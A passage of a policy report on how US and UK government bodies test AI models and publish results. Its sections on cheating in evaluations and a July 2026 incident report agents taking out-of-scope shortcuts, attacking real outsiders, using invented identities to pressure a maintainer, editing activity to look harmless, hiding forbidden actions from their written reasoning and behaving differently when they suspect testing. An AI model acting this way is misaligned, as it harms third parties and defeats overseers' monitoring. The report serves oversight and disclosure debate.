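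The reply is that people need to know the flaws of a model they can download. A small company that runs DeepSeek on its own computers has no supplier watching for attacks, and may lack the skill to run its own hijacking tests. Cost and adoption also matter to safety, because a cheap and popular model exposes more people to its flaws. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes how Kimi K3's mixture of strong coding, low prices, open weights and weak guardrails delighted technologists and alarmed security officials when it appeared.

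The reply justifies the tests better than it justifies the choice of models. People who download gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, need a warning just as much. CAISI tested gpt-oss, but only to compare it with DeepSeek. Public reports on every widely used open-weight model, including American ones, would serve users better and be harder to dismiss as trade policy.

Readers can also sort findings by whether they would matter if the rival's models did not exist. A model that answers 94% of malicious requests after a common jailbreak is unsafe even if every competitor does the same. An eight-month lag, by contrast, can only be measured against a competitor. It is useful to officials who plan export controls or military spending, but a user can learn almost nothing from it about whether the model will do harm.

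How CAISI ran the Chinese models also limits what ordinary users can learn from the results. It downloaded the weights for GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, without the extra filters a company may add to its online service. In the security and safeguard tests, it ran the American models with their public filters on. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between running GLM-5.2 itself and renting an American model. It could be wrong for people who use Z.ai's own website, so a public safety tester would want to test that service as well.

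### Persuasion, flattery and disclosure

British testers have put more work into studying how conversations with AI models affect people. The largest of these studies is about political persuasion, and AISI announced its publication in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 people talked to one of 19 language models, some of which the researchers had trained to persuade. The conversations covered 707 political issues. The researchers measured how much people's opinions changed and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

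Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions up to 27%. These increases are relative, so a model that had moved opinion by 8 points would move it by about 12 after a 51% increase. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to include more information, and they also made the models less accurate.

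The institute's study of chatbots and voters, published that September, covered normal use instead. A survey of 2,499 people found that 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot around the 2024 election for political information relevant to their vote. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot improved political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

The two studies are compatible because the models had different instructions. Chatbots told to persuade became less truthful, while chatbots answering ordinary questions left people better informed. The persuasion study is more relevant to officials worried about a campaign or a foreign state misusing a model, and the other study to those worried about the average voter. The studies also show a limit of the American count of Chinese government claims, which records what a model writes but not whether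 anyone believes it. To measure influence, CAISI would have to run a trial with human readers.

Flattery is also a problem in ordinary use. In *Ask Don't Tell* (April 2026), the institute's researchers gave models the same content as a question or a statement, and with more or less certainty. Models flattered users more when they made a statement, especially a confident one in the first person. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced flattery more than telling it not to flatter. Someone like the man who believed that his neighbours were sending him messages through the television is likely to state the belief with conviction, which is the phrasing models are least likely to challenge.

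RealityTest, a benchmark from June, measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. A model that denies being AI could mislead a lonely user, and would also be useful to a fraudster. The benchmark is based on the ways real users try to find out, and it covers five languages and both text and speech. Speech matters because a caller has fewer clues than a reader. The institute has a separate partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs on the security and social effects of voice AI.

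The institute built a method for measuring how much text-based models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The method involves an attacker, as national security tests usually do, but this attacker wants money and the victims are members of the public. A model does well if it gives a mediocre criminal little help at any stage of the scheme, from finding a victim to collecting the money.

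### How the aim shapes the method

CAISI compares models with an American model because its mandate includes the state of international competition, whereas the voter study compared people who used a chatbot with people who searched the internet. If every chatbot misled voters equally, CAISI's method would show no difference between countries, but the British trials would still show the harm.

The tests also assume different kinds of users. For its hijacking and jailbreak tests, CAISI looked for the attack that worked best on each model, since a capable adversary would do the same. RealityTest starts from how ordinary people phrase their questions. Testers who used only expert attacks would learn little about flattery, because users don't have to trick a model into agreeing with them.

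The choice between peak capability and average harm has the largest effect on the size of a study. One completed attack on a cyber range shows that a model can do it, so ten runs can be informative. An average effect on people is usually small compared with the differences between them, so researchers need far more participants. For two equal groups, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level is roughly:

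people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If it is 25 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 390 people per group, and detecting a 1-point effect takes about 9,800. This helps explain why the persuasion study needed tens of thousands of people. A 1-point effect can still be worth finding, because a popular chatbot has millions of users.

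Averages can, however, hide severe harm to a small group. Suppose a chatbot lowers wellbeing by 20 points for the 2% of users who are already ill and does nothing to everyone else. The average falls by only 0.4 points, and a trial on the general public would need about 61,000 people per group to detect it. A trial on already ill users alone would need about 25 per group. Testers who want to protect children or people with mental illness therefore have to study them separately.

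### Children and people with mental illness

Government bodies have done some work in this area, but much of it does not test how a chatbot treats a child or an ill adult. None of the titles that UK AISI published up to late October 2026 is about how chatbots treat users in either group, though its work on flattery and its trials on emotional dependence are relevant to both. In the United States, CAISI focuses on weapons and hacking, so it has little reason to take up the subject.

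In December 2025 the institute described how it works with other parts of government and outside experts to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Testing for this material is unusually difficult because a safeguard test normally involves trying to make the model produce the forbidden output, and making or possessing such images is a crime, even for a tester. In November 2025 the British government proposed changing the law so that ministers could authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can generate such images. The change would let them find faults before a model is released instead of after the images had spread.

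Regulators have mostly dealt with children's conversations with chatbots by questioning companies. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The next month, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to four providers of AI companions. These demands can reveal that a company has done no testing. But regulators must rely on each company's choice of test, and results from different methods won't be comparable.

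For mental illness, the nearest thing to a government test is medical device regulation. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met in November 2025 to discuss devices that use generative AI to treat psychiatric conditions. A manufacturer seeking approval for such a device must supply evidence that it is safe. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside this system because its maker does not sell it as a treatment, though ill people may use it as one.

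A government tester could fill part of the gap without much new science. Clinicians would write realistic profiles, and a model would play the user, because researchers could not ethically assign ill people to a chatbot they expected to harm them. Other clinicians would then mark whether the chatbot encouraged a delusion, missed a sign of suicidal intent or pointed the user towards help. The test would need a long series of conversations because a reply that looks harmless on its own may be one of a hundred that support the same false belief. This would measure the chatbot's behaviour, but testers would still need health records or surveys to learn how often that behaviour makes real people worse.

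The testers would also need to run enough conversations to catch rare failures. If a chatbot went badly wrong in one conversation in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Having clinicians mark them all would be expensive, but a model could pick out the ones they should read.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which began in July 2026 and is separate from CAISI's work, could eventually host this kind of test. Outside organisations submit a task and a private dataset, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the models on data that they cannot have seen in training. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the opening tasks are controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking variants in human genomes, and "public safety visual event recognition". The public safety task has 3,000 trials in which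 a model must spot emergencies in images. It measures whether AI can help the emergency services, not whether AI harms its users.

The programme is open to new subjects, and NIST plans to add language tasks. A hospital or health agency could submit a private set of conversations with distressed users. NIST (2026) intends to publish scores under each model's name, so doctors and parents could see them. But participation is voluntary, and a developer whose chatbot did badly with vulnerable users would have little reason to enter it. The programme also started with results from only one model.

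## Models that act without permission, and the risk from testing them

An AI agent can harm people while doing the job its user gave it. Suppose a firm asks an agent to restore a broken service, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to get a missing password. The firm is not the supplier's adversary, and the agent has no ordinary fault, because the persistence that led to the break-in also makes it good at its job. Harm from a system's own behaviour belongs to the public safety aim, but this case could also concern national security. The supplier could be a defence contractor, and its staff would at first have no way of telling the agent from a foreign spy.

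*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so an event in which an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions does not count, even if the damage is the same. Whether an event qualifies therefore depends on why the agent acted, which investigators may not know when they have to respond.

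### How much the two institutes work on it

Models that act without permission are a large part of UK AISI's work. Autonomous systems are one of its six research fields, and models acting against instructions were the most common subject of its 2026 posts. It also funds outside research on alignment, the problem of getting models to act as their makers and users intend. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects from a joint fund that had reached £27 million.

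None of CAISI's five focus areas in March 2026 mentioned models that act without permission. Its published tests of agent hijacking involve an attacker, so they don't measure whether a model acts without permission on its own. CAISI came to the subject through incident response, which President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed NIST to extend to AI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented that task in May, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended the workshop that month. Attendees discussed attacks on AI systems together with misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

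This approach is practical because officials must first contain any incident, whatever its cause. But to learn how often models overstep and which models do it most, they need behaviour tests as well as a response plan. UK AISI publishes such tests. CAISI has not published any so far, though it may run some privately under its agreements with developers.

### How often models broke the rules

In July 2026, UK AISI reported its measurements in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The models had to hack a simulated environment to find a hidden string of characters, within a set scope and rules. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model tried a shortcut that was out of scope or forbidden. No prompt encouraged cheating. A second model read the full record of each run and flagged attempts, and staff checked its accuracy against cases they had found by hand. The second model may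 have missed some attempts, so the results are lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

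With 475 runs per model, chance could move each rate by two or three percentage points either way. The order of the three OpenAI models could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too wide for that. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and thinks training methods matter more.

The rates don't measure how serious the attempts were, because looking up a solution online counts the same as attacking a system that isn't the target. In one case, a misconfigured task was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

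Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was not a reliable check, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little better as evidence. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

Unauthorized actions matter even to officials who only want a capability score, because a model that finds the answer by a shortcut looks more skilled than it is. UK AISI's staff review test records manually to keep such successes out of its published scores, but they may not have time to do this before a release.

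### The July 2026 incident

A much more serious incident happened at UK AISI between 25 and 28 July 2026, within days of its publishing that study. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. They had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

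| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but that is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's normal rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. The result also suggests that one model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's, since Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of cheating in the earlier study.

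In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also tried to get other people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code by sending them messages and files. The institute found no resulting harm, but it said that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because people were vigilant.

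The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun three days earlier, so outsiders had already been exposed for days.

The institute gave several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt wrongly implied that it had no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain their behavior. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved.

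It also said that it had not expected agents to use their internet access against real people. This is only partly convincing. The model given the impossible task had attacked the institute and not a stranger, but its behavior had already shown that an agent unable to complete its task might take its attack onto the open internet.

As AISI stressed, no agent escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from other systems. The agents did not need to escape, because the testers had given them internet access. Whether they escaped made no difference to the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a test.

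Other testers had made similar choices. A second independent tester disclosed its own cases on the day the institute published its report, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the two disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic models had tried to compromise outside systems and sometimes succeeded.

### Why Mythos 5 carried on

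During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute examined whether that explained the attack. They replayed the run from just before the attack, with simulated tools and no internet. An agent on a long task relies on a summary of its earlier work, so they edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

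After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every replay, even with 16 additions. The researchers then added a section with an instruction not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 replays (exact 95% confidence interval: 3% to 31%). A plain prohibition is therefore easy to add and very effective, but a tester can't rely on it to protect outsiders.

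A government test that consists of questions may not show how a model will act, because a model could correctly answer questions about what it is allowed to do and then do something else during a long task. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it noticed that it might be under evaluation.

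Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for its conclusions more often than the other models. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding tool, although a human maintainer using such a tool would have them too. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". It could mislead a system that monitors the model's reasoning.

### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

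UK AISI also built simulations to test whether other models would do the same. On 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack, which Mythos 5 had also attempted, tampers with software that the real target relies on. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an evaluation of this behaviour across 100 varied scenarios and eight models, including GPT-6 Astra. Each scenario gives the model a cybersecurity challenge and tests whether it attacks people or organisations unconnected with the challenge.

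OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which states that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both findings can be right, because most coding tasks give an agent little reason to attack anyone, while a hard hacking challenge gives it both the skills and a reason to look for another way in. A company choosing a coding assistant would learn more from OpenAI's result, and an organization planning cyber tests from the institute's.

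Models increasingly recognise simulations, which makes both results less reliable. A model might attack because it has correctly worked out that no real people are involved, or hold back because it suspects that its conduct is being tested. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays of the July incident for this reason. But its researchers still advise testers to take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously, even when the model says that the setting is fake. A model can be wrong about that, as Mythos 5 was when it said the same about real people.

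### Publishing the failure and changing the tests

UK AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. It had first told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties.

Willison (2026), a software developer, summed up the affair by saying that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". The institute published what happened, although it had reasons to keep quiet, since it depends on developers' goodwill and had just shown that its own tests could endanger the public. Its set-up was common practice, so other testers could have repeated the mistake if they had not been told about it. Publication also let outsiders dispute the institute's explanation.

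The institute investigated its own test and shared findings with Anthropic, which published a parallel analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both had a stake in who was blamed, so the institute is also giving the records to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

Meanwhile the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work, after making three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

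- Staff control internet access more tightly and have to justify granting it.
- Monitoring follows each test while it runs, so that it can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Staff reassess the design of each test, including whether the model can solve the task by the intended route.

The pause was also bad for safety, because during it OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber capability. The changes have not ended configuration mistakes either. One gave the models extra access in the Zero Energy results published in December.

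### What to decide before a test

CAISI's ten practices, written with the NSA and CISA, are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They cover stages from preparation to public reporting. A testing body could turn them into four sets of decisions to make before the first run.

| Decision | What the practices recommend | Question to settle |
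|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Give agents only the access they need, through a list of approved connections where possible | Which outside systems can the agent reach, and who approved each one? |
| Live monitoring | Watch for unexpected activity, test the monitors, and build ways to stop an agent fast | Who or what can end a run, and how quickly? |
| Notifying those affected | Keep evidence, let outsiders report problems, and coordinate with affected parties | Who will warn outsiders, and how can they reach the testers? |
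| Disclosure | Notify government and share information publicly | Who decides what to publish, and by when? |

Isolation makes a cyber test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Testers can recover much of the realism by copying the tools an agent needs into the closed network. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend telling agents clearly what is out of bounds, but designing security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit its flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, warns in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It also advises testers to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

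Live monitoring should respond to an agent's actions, regardless of its written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A rule that stops the run whenever an agent contacts an unapproved system would work even if the reasoning showed no sign of wrongdoing.

National security and public safety can conflict over notification. Someone whose computer an agent has attacked needs to know at once, but a security agency may not want to reveal what it was testing. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the American practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices call for coordination with affected parties, but they are voluntary, so they give victims no right to a warning. A testing body could fix this for its own tests by promising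 in advance not to delay warnings for the sake of secrecy, even if it withholds details about the model.

Testing bodies should also decide in advance how to handle near-misses, which the practices define as events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. In UK AISI's impossible task, a model went through an outside service to attack the institute, which would have qualified as at least a near-miss. If such an event had automatically suspended internet access until someone reviewed what happened, the agents in the July exercise might never have reached the maintainer.

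## Deciding who receives the results

A test result protects people only if it reaches someone who can act on it. But each additional reader makes it more likely that an attacker or a competitor will see it too. The table lists the possible recipients, roughly from the smallest group to the largest.

| Recipient | What it can do with a result | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fix the model, strengthen its filters or delay its release | The test questions, if the developer then trains models on them |
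| Security agencies | Prepare defences and watch for attackers with the new skill | Little to outsiders, though an agency may keep a flaw secret for its own attacks |
| Allied governments | Warn their own industries and repeat the test | Intelligence methods, and commercial details that help rival firms |
| Operators of vital services | Mend their networks, change suppliers or restrict a model | A weakness that nobody has fixed yet, since there are thousands of operators |
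| Legislators | Change the law, provide money and question officials | Selected details that suit one party |
| Researchers | Repeat the test and find mistakes in it | Methods that attackers can reuse |
| The public | Choose products and judge the government's work | Everything, to every adversary |

Officials whose aim is national security can often stop after the first three rows, which include the people who defend the state. Officials whose aim is public safety usually need to go further down the list. If a model can break into small, badly protected networks, its developer can improve the filters and an intelligence agency can watch for attacks, but only a clinic's own technician can fix the clinic's network. In the European Union, confidentiality law partly determines who receives the results, while American and British officials have more discretion.

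The same result can help both defenders and attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's network during one of OpenAI's own tests. According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter signed by five Democrats, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American frontier models refused too much of the work. With a published comparison of what each model refuses, the company would have known in advance which one to use, but so would criminals.

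### The halt of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo, summarising the story, described this as a pause while agencies put the order into effect, and said officials were increasingly worried that people would misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House gave the Journal no specific reason. A spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

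The order suggests that one motive was secrecy, since a public CAISI score could have revealed part of what the order's classified cyber benchmark was meant to protect. That would justify withholding cyber results, but it would not explain a halt to other kinds of review.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the centre's role, who said it was still evaluating frontier models and doing research as before. Most readers of its work were now inside government and the AI companies.

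Even before the halt, CAISI had published almost none of the more than 40 evaluations that NIST counted as complete in May. That count covers work under agreements with developers, so it probably leaves out the Chinese models, which CAISI can download without anyone's permission. On NIST's list of the centre's releases, the latest report devoted to an American model is a joint test of OpenAI's o1 with the British institute, from December 2024.

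### Which models the halt affected

After the halt, NIST released three assessments of Chinese models and the October guidance on incidents. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The draft guidance on uplift studies followed on 24 November. The gap in model reports was also short. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July, less than six weeks after the halt became known. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out six days later.

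No report on an American model has appeared since June. The assessments of Chinese models include American models only for comparison. In their text on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI don't name the American models whose results they averaged. A company would learn very little from these reports about whether a particular American model was safe to use.

The halt has mainly affected American models. It is unclear whether officials intended this, because the instruction is not public. They may have exempted Chinese models from the start or made an exception in July, and the published record fits either explanation. CAISI had no regular series of reports on American models, but the halt may have stopped reports that outsiders never knew about.

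A pause while agencies carried out the order was easier to defend in June than it is now. The White House finished the testing framework by 1 August, but four months later CAISI had still not published a review of an American model.

Reports on Chinese models have lost some content too, though for a different reason. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study both and publish its findings "as appropriate". But CAISI's May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro already left out such findings, so the June instruction can't have caused the first omission. The centre may have stopped running the tests or be keeping the results private.

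### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, was among the first to object. In a letter of 26 June, he asked the White House officials Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His office released the letter as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the NSA's role in testing and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that published findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

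Budd's second argument was about the kind of report that CAISI resumed three weeks later. His first argument applies equally to American models, but officials have not changed their position on those.

The five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, mostly about the government's restrictions on American models. They asked what standards officials used to decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies made that decision, and whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

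Ten days later Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify blocking CAISI's reports. He also asked why the centre had removed information about its testing agreements from the web. Khanna set a deadline of 1 September.

Lutnick's department has a poor record of answering such letters. On 16 October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years or produced "a single responsive document" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint shows how little a legislator can do when an agency won't hand over a finding, though it covered the department's work in general and isn't evidence that officials were guarding AI results in particular. Lofgren, Khanna and the five senators all belonged to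 the minority party, whose members can't issue subpoenas on their own.

### The unpublished testing framework

The rules for testing are as hard to obtain as the results. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, requested the voluntary framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued for it on 1 September. It also asked for the names of the trusted partners. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

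The government's reply of 30 October lists 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withholds every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies specifying which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The last is a draft executive order from May, which includes discussion with government lawyers about legal authority.

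The reasons for withholding the partners' names are fairly strong. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists received for national security purposes. A rival company could use such a list to find customers, and a thief could use it to find the least protected organisation with access to a dangerous model.

The reasons for withholding the framework are weaker. The government cites, among other grounds, the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. But in August, a White House official explaining to Axios why the framework would stay private implied that it was unclassified. Someone may have classified all or part of it, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November.

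The secrecy affects more than the few developers who submit models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any allied government could be a trusted partner. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) found that smaller and open-source developers feared losing customers to models that looked government-approved. They could not easily reassure those customers without knowing what the approval involved.

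Critics of the secrecy hold different views on regulation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders could not learn the logic behind the government's decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, made a similar complaint. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further, arguing that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That overstates the formal power of a voluntary framework, but outsiders can't tell how much pressure developers are under without seeing the text.

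### The reasons for secrecy

A published result may point attackers to a weakness, but the risk depends on how much detail it gives. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it is dangerous, whereas users of a public model can often discover its general abilities themselves. When the two institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, criminals could already have found this out by asking the model. The institutes also gave defenders four days' notice before the planned release of the weights.

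The argument for restricting who receives the results is stronger for unreleased models. A foreign intelligence service that saw a high score would learn which developer has a model worth stealing, which it could not easily have found out by itself.

Withholding even a general description of a finding can do harm. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, it did not disclose the security concern behind its order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to the senators, the concern later turned out to be about a narrow jailbreak. Until then, businesses that used the models couldn't tell whether their work was at risk or how long to wait before changing suppliers. Officials could have described the scope of the problem without revealing the method.

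The second reason for secrecy is that developers share more in confidence. The American agreements support this to some extent, since developers have given CAISI unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed. They could reasonably refuse if they expected the details to be published immediately.

UK AISI's experience suggests, however, that testers can publish embarrassing results and keep their access. Its reports on cheating and on the July incident named the OpenAI and Anthropic models that behaved worst. Anthropic still cooperated with the institute's investigation, and by 1 December the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released only in November. This evidence is incomplete, because outsiders would not know if a developer had quietly begun withholding information.

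### The reasons for openness

Openness helps people catch errors, as it did with the flawed method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. More recently, readers of the Kimi K3 assessment could account for the mismatch in safeguards only because the testers disclosed it.

Publication can also reveal that several organisations are making the same mistake. In early August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Irregular, the outside evaluator, had given the model internet access through a set-up error. Nolan reported that Irregular described the error as the same type that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Until someone published an account, other testers had no particular reason to check their own set-ups for it.

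A second argument for openness is that buyers and defenders can act on published results. A company that learned from CAISI how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek's agents had good reason to keep those agents away from its email. But neither Budd nor CAISI has shown that companies did this, and a small clinic is unlikely to read a technical report. Defenders are more likely to hear of a result if a body they already listen to passes it on, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did with its December warning to all organisations.

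The claim that openness builds trust is harder to test. While CAISI's findings are secret, officials can't easily disprove the suspicion that White House staff soften them. The one-sided record since June also makes CAISI's criticism of Chinese models less persuasive abroad, even where the measurements are sound. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", but CAISI's status as a civilian agency did not protect its right to publish.

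### What UK AISI publishes, delays and withholds

The British institute described its approach to evaluations in February 2024. It said it would keep the details of its methods confidential, because people who knew them could manipulate the tests. It planned to publish selected results and leave out proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

By 2026 the AI Security Institute was publishing a good deal. It named the models in its studies of cheating and hacking, gave the number of runs, and described its own failure in the July incident. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives the government's reasons for publishing, which include transparency, public understanding and trust. The government also wanted to "highlight the world-leading technical work" of the institute, which is a reason to publish successes. The incident report made the institute look careless,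 so it is better evidence of openness than the Trends Report.

Some results come out late. The first Trends Report appeared in December 2025 and covered two years of testing. The AI Security Institute's first public analysis of the open-weight lag, in July 2026, included a figure from internal evaluations of models released by September 2025. Officials planning network defences could have used that figure earlier, and an average lag seems unlikely to have helped an attacker.

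The institute still withholds its most sensitive work, but it shares findings privately with AI companies, national security partners and other governments. Sharing a new weakness privately, rather than announcing it or keeping it secret, gives the developer a chance to fix it before many people know about it.

Developers publish some of those private findings. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may not have credited or published what it told them. Developers control the wording of these reports, so a tester that relies on them to publish its findings should at least keep the right to correct a misleading account.

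British ministers have not bound themselves to any of this by law. The institute publishes largely by choice, and a minister could tell it to stop as abruptly as American officials told CAISI to.

### Partial disclosure

A testing body can publish a summary of its results without its methods. UK AISI did this for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. It published the models' success rates, times and costs, which a network operator can use to judge how cheap such an attack has become, but left out the instructions an attacker would need to repeat it. But readers have to trust the tester to disclose its own mistakes, such as the misconfiguration that gave the models extra access. The five senators similarly asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex.

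An evaluation body can also delay publication until the developer has fixed the problem. Security researchers often do this with software flaws, and commonly give the maker 90 days. With a fixed deadline, someone has to justify any extension. CAISI's pause had no public end date, so nobody had to explain why it was still in force in December.

Outside reviewers can check results that the public can't see. UK AISI is giving the records of its July incident to METR for this purpose. Reviewers of classified tests would need security clearances, which staff at several federally funded research centres already have.

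The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a broader system, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Voluntary company fees would fund the system. Developers could then no longer pick auditors they expected to be lenient. However, auditors without clearances could not check the NSA's benchmark, and a company with something to hide might decline to join.

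### Sharing a filter in place of a finding

A government can sometimes share a tool without sharing the finding. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, knows which questions suggest that someone is trying to build one. In 2024 it began working with Anthropic to test the company's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. A detailed public report would have been risky because it could have shown readers which of the models' answers were correct.

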